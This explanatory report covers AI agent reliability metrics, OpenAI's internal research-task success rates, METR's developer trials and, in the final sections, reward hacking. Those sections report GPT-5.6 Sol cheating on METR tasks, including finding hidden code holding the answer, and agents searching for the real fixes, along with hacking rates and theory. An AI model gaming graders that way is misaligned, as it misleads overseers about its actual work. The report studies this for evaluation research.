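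Agents with the same accuracy can differ in how consistently they handle a given request. Suppose two refund agents both succeed 70% of the time. The steady agent always handles the same 70% of requests and always fails on the rest. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of handling any request, so it may fail tomorrow on one it handled today. If each attempts every request five times, the steady agent succeeds all five times on 70% of them, but the erratic agent does so on only about 17% (0.7^5).

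### Four scores

To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²,

and they average this over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. The preprint of February 2026 used a faulty formula that gave every task with mixed results a zero, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. The corrected formula is somewhat generous when there are only five runs. An agent that succeeded half the time by pure chance would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and the erratic refund agent would score about 0.33 instead of 0.16.

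The overall consistency score also covers how the agent works. One part measures whether it takes the same types of action, and in the same order, in each run. Another measures how much its costs and running time vary.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. To change the conditions, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail, altered data formats (14:00 became 2:00 PM, for example), and rephrased the instructions.

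To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100%. The score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence as a fraction and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It combines calibration and discrimination, which they also report separately. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on, for example, about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its successes from its failures.

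For safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount. The score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations),

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average could hide rare catastrophes. The safety score can hide them too. An agent that breaks a minor rule on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that does something disastrous on 1%.

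The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the four dimensions and adds two, recoverability and governability, for agents that keep a memory or act on outside systems. Recoverability is how well the agent recovers from failures, and governability is how well people can control it.

### What improved between 2024 and 2026

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One of its two benchmarks is GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. The other is the airline part of τ-bench, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds for a simulated customer. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. They also turned off the deliberate randomness in how models choose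 words where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the agents tested.

Accuracy rose steadily over the period. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The results may differ because a τ-bench agent has a short list of tools and a written policy, while a GAIA agent can go anywhere on the web.

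Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to take the same types of action from one run to the next, but in a different order.

Rephrasing an instruction made little difference to most leading models on τ-bench, but it lowered the accuracy of several on GAIA. A GAIA agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and carry the misunderstanding through every later step. Some rephrasings changed the task, however. In one published example, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became a question about the population of Paris, so the agent no longer had to identify the country or its capital.

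Most agents coped well with failing tools, possibly because they saw few of the failures. The test software made 20% of tool calls fail but, according to the published outline of the code, retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. At those rates, agents would see an error on only about 2% of calls. *Claw-Eval* (2026) used a harsher test, in which up to 60% of calls returned an error or a delay. The share of tasks that agents passed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they passed all three times fell sharply. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model, passed only 56.5% of tasks on all three attempts at the highest fault rate.

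Larger models generally had better calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model varies more because it has more ways to solve a task. Another explanation is that an agent that always fails gets the same outcome consistency score as one that always succeeds. In the tracker's table of 15 agents, the least accurate, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, and only the four most accurate agents score higher.

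### How far accuracy and reliability can diverge

Across the 15 agents in the same table, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, which seems to contradict the main finding. Most of this comes from predictability, which correlates with accuracy at 0.93. Accuracy correlates less strongly with outcome consistency (0.43) and robustness (0.31).

Predictability tracks accuracy partly for mathematical reasons. An agent that always states 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, and every agent was severely overconfident on τ-bench. Even if an agent always states its true average accuracy, its score rises from 0.75 to 0.91 when that accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, even though it is no better at telling its successes from its failures. The overall score therefore counts some of the gain in accuracy a second time, and the rest of the improvement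 is smaller than it looks. However, robustness, which makes up a third of the score, had little room to rise because most agents were already near the maximum.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that measuring reliability separately is redundant because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They accept this only for an agent with perfect accuracy, and reply that current models are far from perfect. But high accuracy limits inconsistency well before it reaches 100%. If an agent's average accuracy is *a*, the share of tasks it passes five times in a row is between *a*^5, if all tasks are equally hard for it, and *a*, if it always passes or always fails each task.

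| Average accuracy | Tasks passed five times running: lowest possible | Highest possible | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 70% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 33% | 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 59% | 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 77% | 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 95% | 99% | 0.96 |

An agent with 70% accuracy on a benchmark may or may not be consistent, but one with 99% accuracy almost certainly is. The best models have reached close to 99% on some benchmarks, including the telecom part of τ-bench. However, high accuracy implies consistency only on the tasks and conditions tested, so these agents could still fail when a customer phrases a request differently.

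### Repeated runs with newer models

As of late November 2026, Princeton's tracker still included no models released after May, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed since then. Other researchers have run newer models repeatedly, but none measured all four dimensions.

Several results suggest that stronger models are much more consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involve calling simulated web services. The share of tasks a model passed at least once ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, but the share it passed all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. For the leading models, this second share was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average pass rate, while for GPT-5.4 mini it was 26.3 points below. In this benchmark, the leading models therefore tend to fail the same tasks each time. Some of those failures may come from the benchmark itself,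 because the instructions for certain tasks leave out steps that the grader checks, and no model ever passed those tasks.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents diagnosing the causes of faults. It ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times on each case. Sol improved on Luna mainly by consistently solving cases that Luna solved only sometimes. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol.

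In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied the original study's framework to CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Among the five OpenAI models they tested, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. They describe the sample as small, and this isn't an independent replication, because the two teams overlap.

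These results don't directly contradict the finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. Tasks that a small model always fails raise its outcome consistency, but they don't add to a count of tasks passed every time. A shop mostly cares about how many tasks its agent passes every time, although knowing which requests the agent will always get wrong can also help.

Agents remain much less consistent on some harder tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time. On a common set of 50 tasks, results varied between runs on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents have to experiment on a circuit's pins to work out what it does and rebuild it. GPT-6 Astra passed five of 18 tasks in both attempts, or seven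 when it had guidance about what the circuit does. Claude Opus 5.5 passed six in both attempts, with or without guidance. These counts treat a task failed once the same as a task failed twice, so they mix inconsistency with inability. But each model's scores on the same task also differed between attempts, by an average of 7 to 16 percentage points.

Task length also affects reliability. Across all the models in *APIFlow-Bench*, pass rates fell from 92.9% on single tasks to 74.4% on chains of 20, after excluding the suspect chains. If failures were independent, the rate on those chains would have been about 41%, although the chains also skip some of the intermediate checks. In 77% of the failed long runs, the agent did the work correctly but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of those cases came from two of the nine simulated settings, so they may not be typical of long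 tasks.

The evidence so far suggests that the gap has narrowed for the strongest models on structured tasks that a program can check. It doesn't show the same for open-ended work, where Rabanser and colleagues found the least progress.

An agent can have a stable average pass rate but give inconsistent results on individual tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks that involve operating parts of a web page. The model passed 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed result, about 24 from pass to fail and about 24 from fail to pass. A team comparing an update with the old version task by task therefore needs repeated runs of both to avoid mistaking this ordinary variation for an effect of the update.

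The harness also affects the result, and the original study used only one per benchmark. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) combined four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks and found that the best harness depended on both the model and the benchmark. In an extreme example from CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 reproduced 94.9% of the results with OpenAI's Codex harness and 51.3% with the CORE-Agent harness, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% with CORE-Agent. A reliability score therefore applies to a model and harness together.

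When an agent's results vary between runs, the team still has to find out why. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers three possible causes: randomness in the model or its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan from run to run. Clearer instructions could help with ambiguity, but not with a web page that sometimes loads too slowly.

### Sending human checks where they are needed

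Even an inconsistent agent can be useful if it signals when it is likely to be wrong. People can rarely check everything an agent does, so they need to know which parts to check.

Princeton's table includes one agent with 80.0% accuracy and a discrimination of 0.54, and another with 74.6% and 0.75. Suppose each does 1,000 tasks, and staff can check the 200 results in which it has the least confidence and recognise every mistake they look at. If confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for successes and failures, staff would catch about 47 of the more accurate agent's 200 mistakes and about 107 of the other's 254. That would leave about 153 undetected mistakes for the more accurate agent and 147 for the other, so better discrimination would make up for a difference of more than five points in accuracy.

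To identify an agent's likely mistakes, a developer needs the agent to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which is called discrimination. Better calibration can't substitute for it. If an agent's confidence is always 20 points too high, a developer can subtract 20, but no such correction helps when right and wrong answers receive the same confidence. Discrimination has improved less than calibration. On GAIA it hasn't clearly improved, and it has become worse in some recent models. On τ-bench newer models generally discriminate better, but for most of them, setting aside the least confident results still raised accuracy no more than setting aside results at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The τ-bench figures are noisy because an agent that passes 80% of 26 tasks fails only about five.

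On CORE-Bench, the agents succeeded in 93% of runs, but their average stated confidence was only 32.1%. Nadgir and colleagues found that stated confidence correlated with the number of error messages an agent had encountered, which was unrelated to whether it succeeded. No agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. A company that had staff review every low-confidence result would have them review nearly everything.

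Timing is also a problem. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was after it had finished the task. That works for a report that somebody will read before using, but a refund agent would have to give a useful warning before it paid the money, when it has less information about how the task went.

Checking only low-confidence results also gives the shop a biased sample, as relying on complaints does, because it misses the mistakes the agent made with confidence. To estimate the overall failure rate, the shop would have to use some of its 200 checks on randomly chosen results. If it used 50 this way and the agent failed on 5% of tasks, the shop would find only two or three mistakes on average.

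## OpenAI's and Google's records of agents doing real research work

AI companies can observe agents at work more closely than almost any other user can, because their researchers give coding agents tasks all day, the companies keep logs, and the people who receive the results are experts. OpenAI used its logs to estimate how often agents succeed at the tasks its own staff give them. *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers January to July, and a second *Research acceleration* post (18 November 2026) continues to October.

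These tasks are closer to what users need than METR's tasks are, because nobody invented them for a test or selected them for automatic scoring. But OpenAI had no control over which tasks the agents received, so the results are hard to compare with benchmark results, or even with its own results from a few months earlier.

### How OpenAI scored its researchers' tasks

OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person. An AI agent, which OpenAI calls an agentic classifier, judged whether each task had succeeded. In the September post, OpenAI doesn't explain how it estimated the human times or selected the sessions. Its usage records cover most but not all of the agents' work, and its term "researcher" includes managers and people who build infrastructure.

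OpenAI calculated success rates only for tasks whose outcome it could determine. Suppose the classifier can determine the outcome of 600 tasks out of 1,000, and the agent succeeded on 276 of those, or 46%. If the agent failed on all the others, its true success rate is 28%, and if it succeeded on all of them, it is 68%. The missing tasks are probably not a random sample, because a training run that crashes leaves a clear record, while nobody may ever find out whether an agent's proposed experiment was the right one to run.

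A Princeton team that includes Rabanser has tried to grade open-ended work of this kind with a method it calls shadow evaluation, described in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two cases are too few to give a success rate. The team also spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, which would be far too slow for a company's daily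 work.

In OpenAI's September figures, a task could count as a success even if a human helped. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are for agents working on their own. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, adds that OpenAI had updated its method by then, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series.

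### Success rates from March to October

The November post gives these rates of unaided success:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Rises this large are unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's September chart omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Even if each rate in the table came from only 50 independent sessions, both rises would be at least two and a half times their standard error.

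Classifier errors could make the reported rise too small or too large. If the classifier wrongly accepted 10% of failures and wrongly rejected 10% of successes throughout, the true rate on the shorter tasks rose from 16% to 45%, which is more than the reported rise. But better models may describe failed work more convincingly, which could lead the classifier to accept more failures over time. If it was accepting 25% of failures by October, the true rate that month was only 32%.

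Success also depends heavily on the type of work. OpenAI reports three of the rates below, and the Russian technology site iXBT reports the other two in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
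| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

The 29% matters for closing the loop because more capable agents require new test environments, which agents still build poorly without help.

Some evidence of progress doesn't depend on the classifier. Researchers are posting fewer questions to one of OpenAI's main internal technical-support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the traffic. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This suggests agents answer many questions well enough, though a researcher may accept a wrong answer without noticing.

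Fitting METR's curve to the success rates gives rough time horizons, if the two groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The curve became flatter because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks. These figures are very uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two rounded rates, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks in the data.

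### The gap between benchmarks and the workplace

Naam estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. This matches the rough figure above partly by luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's result upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes, based on a similar chart, covering a single period, that the company published when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model.

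Naam compares these figures with 80% horizons inferred from benchmark scores, using the relationship between Epoch's index and METR's results. The inferred horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the workplace figures. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, was off by a factor of more than 100. He concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it badly mislead people about what agents can do in real work.

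Part of the gap may come from the benchmark figures of nine and six hours, which were inferred rather than measured. With the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for Mythos Preview, the gaps shrink to about 12-fold and 21-fold. These are probably underestimates, since newer models should have longer horizons.

Differences in human speed could explain more of the gap, since METR's programmers are slower than people who know a project well. Correcting for a tenfold difference in speed, the most that Naam allows, would leave 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold gaps, or about two doublings. Naam still considers the overall discrepancy major. But two doublings take about seven months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, so workplace horizons would be only about seven months behind if they grew at the same rate. The correction may also be too large, because OpenAI's September post refers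 only to the time "a human" would take, which could mean an expert or a newcomer.

Real requests are also sometimes ambiguous or impossible, which strongly affects an 80% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, with its average slope, this cuts the 80% horizon by more than half. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Naam's adjustment for OpenAI is therefore a fair way to measure the model's ability. But the unadjusted figure may be more useful to a researcher who wants to leave an agent alone for an hour, because they have to allow for vague requests and broken tools.

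Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The rough calculation from March to October also suggests this. But both would understate progress if researchers had started giving agents harder work.

### When researchers delegate different work

According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise in success rates. Such changes can hide progress or create the appearance of it. In the following invented example, every task would take a person about three hours, but some are routine and others unfamiliar.

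| Month | Routine share of tasks | Success on routine tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 10% | 22% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 30% | 42% |

In month 2, researchers delegate more routine work, and overall success nearly doubles although the agent has not changed. In month 3, a better model raises the success rate on both kinds of task by 20 percentage points, but researchers respond by giving it more unfamiliar work, so overall success stays at 42%. A developer who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that the agent improved in month 2 and not in month 3. Grouping the tasks by how long they take a human would not help, because they all take about three hours.

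OpenAI's records contain signs of both effects. By August, researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than in January, which would tend to hide progress. But use of agents had also grown notably for technical help and monitoring training runs, the types of work with the highest success rates, which would tend to exaggerate progress. At OpenAI's reported rates, an agent would succeed on 52% of tasks split equally between monitoring and inference code. If monitoring grew to 80% of the tasks, the same agent would succeed on 68%.

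Events unrelated to the agents' ability can also change the mix of models and tasks. After a security incident in July, OpenAI restricted the systems its researchers used for training experiments, and in August it tightened the rules for its Astra model. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%. Researchers had moved some of their work to other models and had probably changed some of their tasks too.

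A developer can correct for changes in the mix of tasks by calculating each month's success rate as if the mix had stayed the same. Waymo similarly weights the human crash rate towards the places where its cars drive. In the invented example, holding routine work at 30% gives success rates of 22%, 22% and 42%, so the improvement appears in the right month. This method needs enough tasks of each type, and it can't detect a change within a type, such as a move from small to large changes in inference code. Running an old model on a sample of new tasks would detect this, but real tasks are hard to repeat because someone has to restore the code, data and running jobs to the state they were in when the agent started.

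### Whether unreliable agents can still speed up research

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful to an expert who can recognise the failures and try again. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. By October, the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

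This use depends on people noticing mistakes, which becomes harder as the volume of work grows. OpenAI's agents now work about 46 hours per researcher per day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days. A researcher who spent all eight hours of a workday checking would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Success rates measured under close supervision may not last if researchers run more agents and check each one less, and subtle mistakes would be more likely to pass as successes.

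Evidence on whether agents speed up AI research as a whole is mixed. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration, though agents had automated some parts of the work. METR found much more acceleration when it investigated Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration and leaves open how much AI contributed. He also criticises Anthropic for making METR redact what he considers the most compelling evidence.

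These findings can all be true, because the companies may differ and because agents can speed up research without being reliable enough to work alone. If an agent saves three hours when it succeeds and the researcher spends half an hour checking every result, the agent saves time overall at any success rate above about 17%. The calculation changes if some failures go unnoticed, because one wrong result can waste days of later work.

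### METR's disappearing control group

A randomised trial can measure more directly whether AI speeds people up. Developers list tasks they plan to do, and researchers randomly choose which ones they may use AI for. Comparing the times with and without AI shows the effect, so nobody has to estimate how long the work would otherwise have taken. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers and found that models from early 2025 slowed them down.

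METR's follow-up data suggest that newer models do speed developers up, but in early 2026 it concluded that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they expected AI to speed up their work, and some participants held back the tasks they expected it to help with most. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw data showed.

Suppose every task takes four hours without AI, and AI halves the time on half of the tasks and makes no difference to the rest. A trial covering all of them would show a saving of 25%. If developers kept four out of five of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, only one in six of the remaining tasks would benefit, and the trial would show a saving of about 8%. Randomisation would still work on the tasks in the trial, but those tasks would no longer represent the developers' ordinary work.

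The reluctance to work without AI is likely to grow. OpenAI asked staff in its research organisation what they would give up to keep access to leading coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. People who value agents this much are unlikely to work without them for a study, so those who join the comparison group may be the ones who gain least from AI.

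Many developers also now run several agents at once, so time per task no longer measures how much they get done. A developer who needs two hours per task without AI finishes two tasks in four hours. With agents, the same developer might work on three tasks in parallel and finish them all in four hours. Each task takes twice as long, but the developer completes 50% more work. Measuring output over a whole day would avoid this mistake, but a trial that randomises whole days or weeks gets far fewer comparisons from each developer and requires them to go without AI for longer.

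METR has explored other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Transcript analysis doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but a person or model has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. As fewer developers work unaided, there will be fewer recent human completion times to check those estimates against.

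## GPT-5.6 Sol and agents that pursue the score instead of the task

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates from one set of runs. The model often passed tasks without doing them, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those passes. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task rules out. In one task, Sol found hidden code that contained the expected answer.

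| How METR treats cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that is more than 16 months of progress.

### Three ways to count the same runs

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense to anyone who wants the work done, because a program that passes its tests through a loophole may not work. But it can understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if there had been no shortcut.

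Counting cheating as success gives a rough upper limit on the model's ability. Someone assessing whether a model could be dangerous may prefer an overestimate to an underestimate. Finding a flaw in a test can also take skill, though not necessarily the skill the test was meant to measure.

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated would be fair if it cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, it would have failed most of the discarded runs, so the remaining runs overstate its ability. SharpInsight had the same problem of missing outcomes with its users.

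Suppose a model makes 80 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves 24 honestly, fails 16 honestly and passes the other 40 by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those runs are discarded and 80% if cheating counts as success. On METR's curve, with the average slope of 0.6, these rates correspond to time horizons of about 6, 26 and 79 hours. If the model could have solved eight of the 40 tasks it cheated on without cheating, its honest success rate would be 40% and its horizon about 10 hours, and none of the three scoring rules gives those figures.

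METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Two of them are far above 16 hours, the point beyond which it considers its suite unreliable. Discarding the cheating runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The 11.3-hour figure is below that limit, but it depends on METR having found all the cheating, because any it missed counts as success. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have given a different time horizon.

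METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable judgement, but because it relies partly on the trend, it is not evidence that Sol was on trend. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

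### What an agent neglects when the grader sees only part of the work

In reward hacking, the agent's own behaviour makes the score misleading, whereas some of the graders described earlier made accidental mistakes. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking follows from measuring only part of what matters. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees shift effort from work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure.

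In Wang and Huang's version, an agent has a limited amount of effort *B* to divide among *N* aspects of quality, and the grader sees only *K* of them. More effort improves each aspect, with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it gave each aspect a weight of

- λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the grader sees it
- (1 − λ)*w* if the grader does not.

Here *w* is how much the user values the aspect, and *r* is how strongly the grader rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score, rather than the user's interest, drives the agent's behaviour.

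Suppose the shop's refund agent has 500 units of effort to divide between getting the amount right, which the grader checks, and choosing the right form of refund, which it doesn't. The shop values both equally, so *w* is 1 for each, and *r* is also 1. If quality is the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights.

| λ | Effort on amount / form | Quality of amount (graded) | Quality of form (ungraded) | Total value to the shop |
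|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 / 250 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 31.6 |
| 0.5 | 400 / 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.8 | 481 / 19 | 21.9 | 4.4 | 26.3 |

When λ rises from 0 to 0.5, the graded quality goes up by 26%, the ungraded quality falls by 37% and the shop is 5% worse off. A developer who looks only at the score will think the agent has improved.

The developer can fix this by having the grader also check the form of the refund, which increases *K*, or by training the agent to care less about the score, which lowers λ. Wang and Huang argue that each makes the other more useful.

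The model fits neglect better than it fits what Sol did. The refund agent in the example still does honest work on the part that the grader sees, whereas Sol sometimes skipped the work altogether. One can extend the model by treating a shortcut as a way to raise the graded quality with little effort. Shortcuts then become more attractive as honest work gets harder, so one would expect the most cheating on the hardest tasks.

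### Whether more capable agents outgrow their graders

This model does not show that reward hacking gets worse as agents become more capable. If greater capability means a larger effort budget, a more capable refund agent might have 2,000 units instead of 500. With λ at 0.5, it puts 1,600 into the amount of the refund and 400 into its form. The ungraded quality doubles from 10 to 20, which is higher than the weaker agent achieved even when it ignored the score. The shop still gets 5% less value than it would from the best division of effort, but twice as much as it got from the weaker agent.

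The pessimistic result requires assuming that graders cover less of agents' work as agents improve. Wang and Huang call this assumption plausible but not undeniable. They argue that more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work, and that a fixed grader captures less of it. From this they conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents would start putting effort into making their work harder to grade, and that users could then be worse off with a better agent. They have not proved either conjecture, and they ran no experiments.

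What they do try to prove concerns the number of tools. With *T* tools, they assume that there are at least

*T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2

aspects of quality, one for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact, where α is the share of pairs that do. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 aspects and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that can afford five checks per tool would cover 91% of the aspects with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. The share covered tends to zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

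This may be too pessimistic, because one check can cover many combinations of tools. If the shop's grader compares the final state of the order with the correct state, the check works whichever tools the agent used. Wang and Huang reply that an overall score is only one number, so it can guide the agent in only one direction. But in their model the total value to the user is also one number, and an agent rewarded for an accurate measure of it would have no reason to neglect anything. The problem is therefore that graders leave out things users care about, and a grader that uses few measurements doesn't always do that.

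Wang and Huang also say that harm rises as coverage falls, but the earlier result they cite doesn't establish this. In the refund example, with λ at 0.5 and one graded aspect, the loss is 5.1% with one ungraded aspect, 3.5% with nine of equal value, and 0.5% with 100. The graded aspect still gets more than its share of effort, but the excess becomes small compared with everything else the agent does. The losses would not shrink like this if the grader's reward for that aspect grew with the size of the task.

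There is some evidence for and against Wang and Huang's assumption. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between measured and real performance widened when agents had more steps in which to improve their score, which suggests that longer work gives them more room for exploitation. But evaluators can also improve their graders. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that uncovered many cases of cheating. The assumption would be wrong if such reviews improved at least as fast as the agents did.

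### How often newer models exploit graders

Hacking rates vary widely from test to test. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of tasks and exploited none, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate of any model, at 13.9%. On Kernel-Bench, which asks models to write fast code for graphics chips, *SpecBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hacked 84.0% of the time. GPT-5.1-Codex did so less often, at 70.5%, but its scores exceeded its real performance by more. The 0% and the 84% don't contradict each other, because the tests use different tasks and define hacking differently, but a low rate on one test is poor evidence that a model is honest on another.

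In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine models on 20 programming tasks that had not appeared in public benchmarks. The tasks came from the large projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, and each model attempted each task three times. Gui removed the real fixes from the environment and cut off the internet, so the models could look for the answers but not find them. Nearly every model looked, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and more models tended to look on harder tasks. This fits the idea that shortcuts become attractive as honest work gets harder.

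Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception and showed nothing that Gui considered cheating. In 2025, outside developers had reported that Claude models looked up later fixes while attempting SWE-bench tasks, and Gui concludes that Anthropic has since resolved the problem. Gui did not test any GPT models.

Newer models from other companies were not always less likely to look for the answer. On nine of the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, Kimi K2.7 Code never looked for it, while the newer Kimi K3 did on three. MiniMax M2.7 and the newer M3.1 Flash each did on eight. The tenth task is not counted because it required searching installed software. With only three attempts per task, the difference between the two Kimi models could be partly chance.

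It is debatable whether all of this was cheating. Gui counts an agent that searches the computer for a newer copy of the source code as a serious offender. But a programmer repairing an old version of Linux would be sensible to check whether somebody had already fixed the bug. Looking for an existing fix is cheating here only because the test is meant to measure whether the model can work out the repair. A developer who wants to penalise this in tests but not in use has to tell the agent which sources it may consult.

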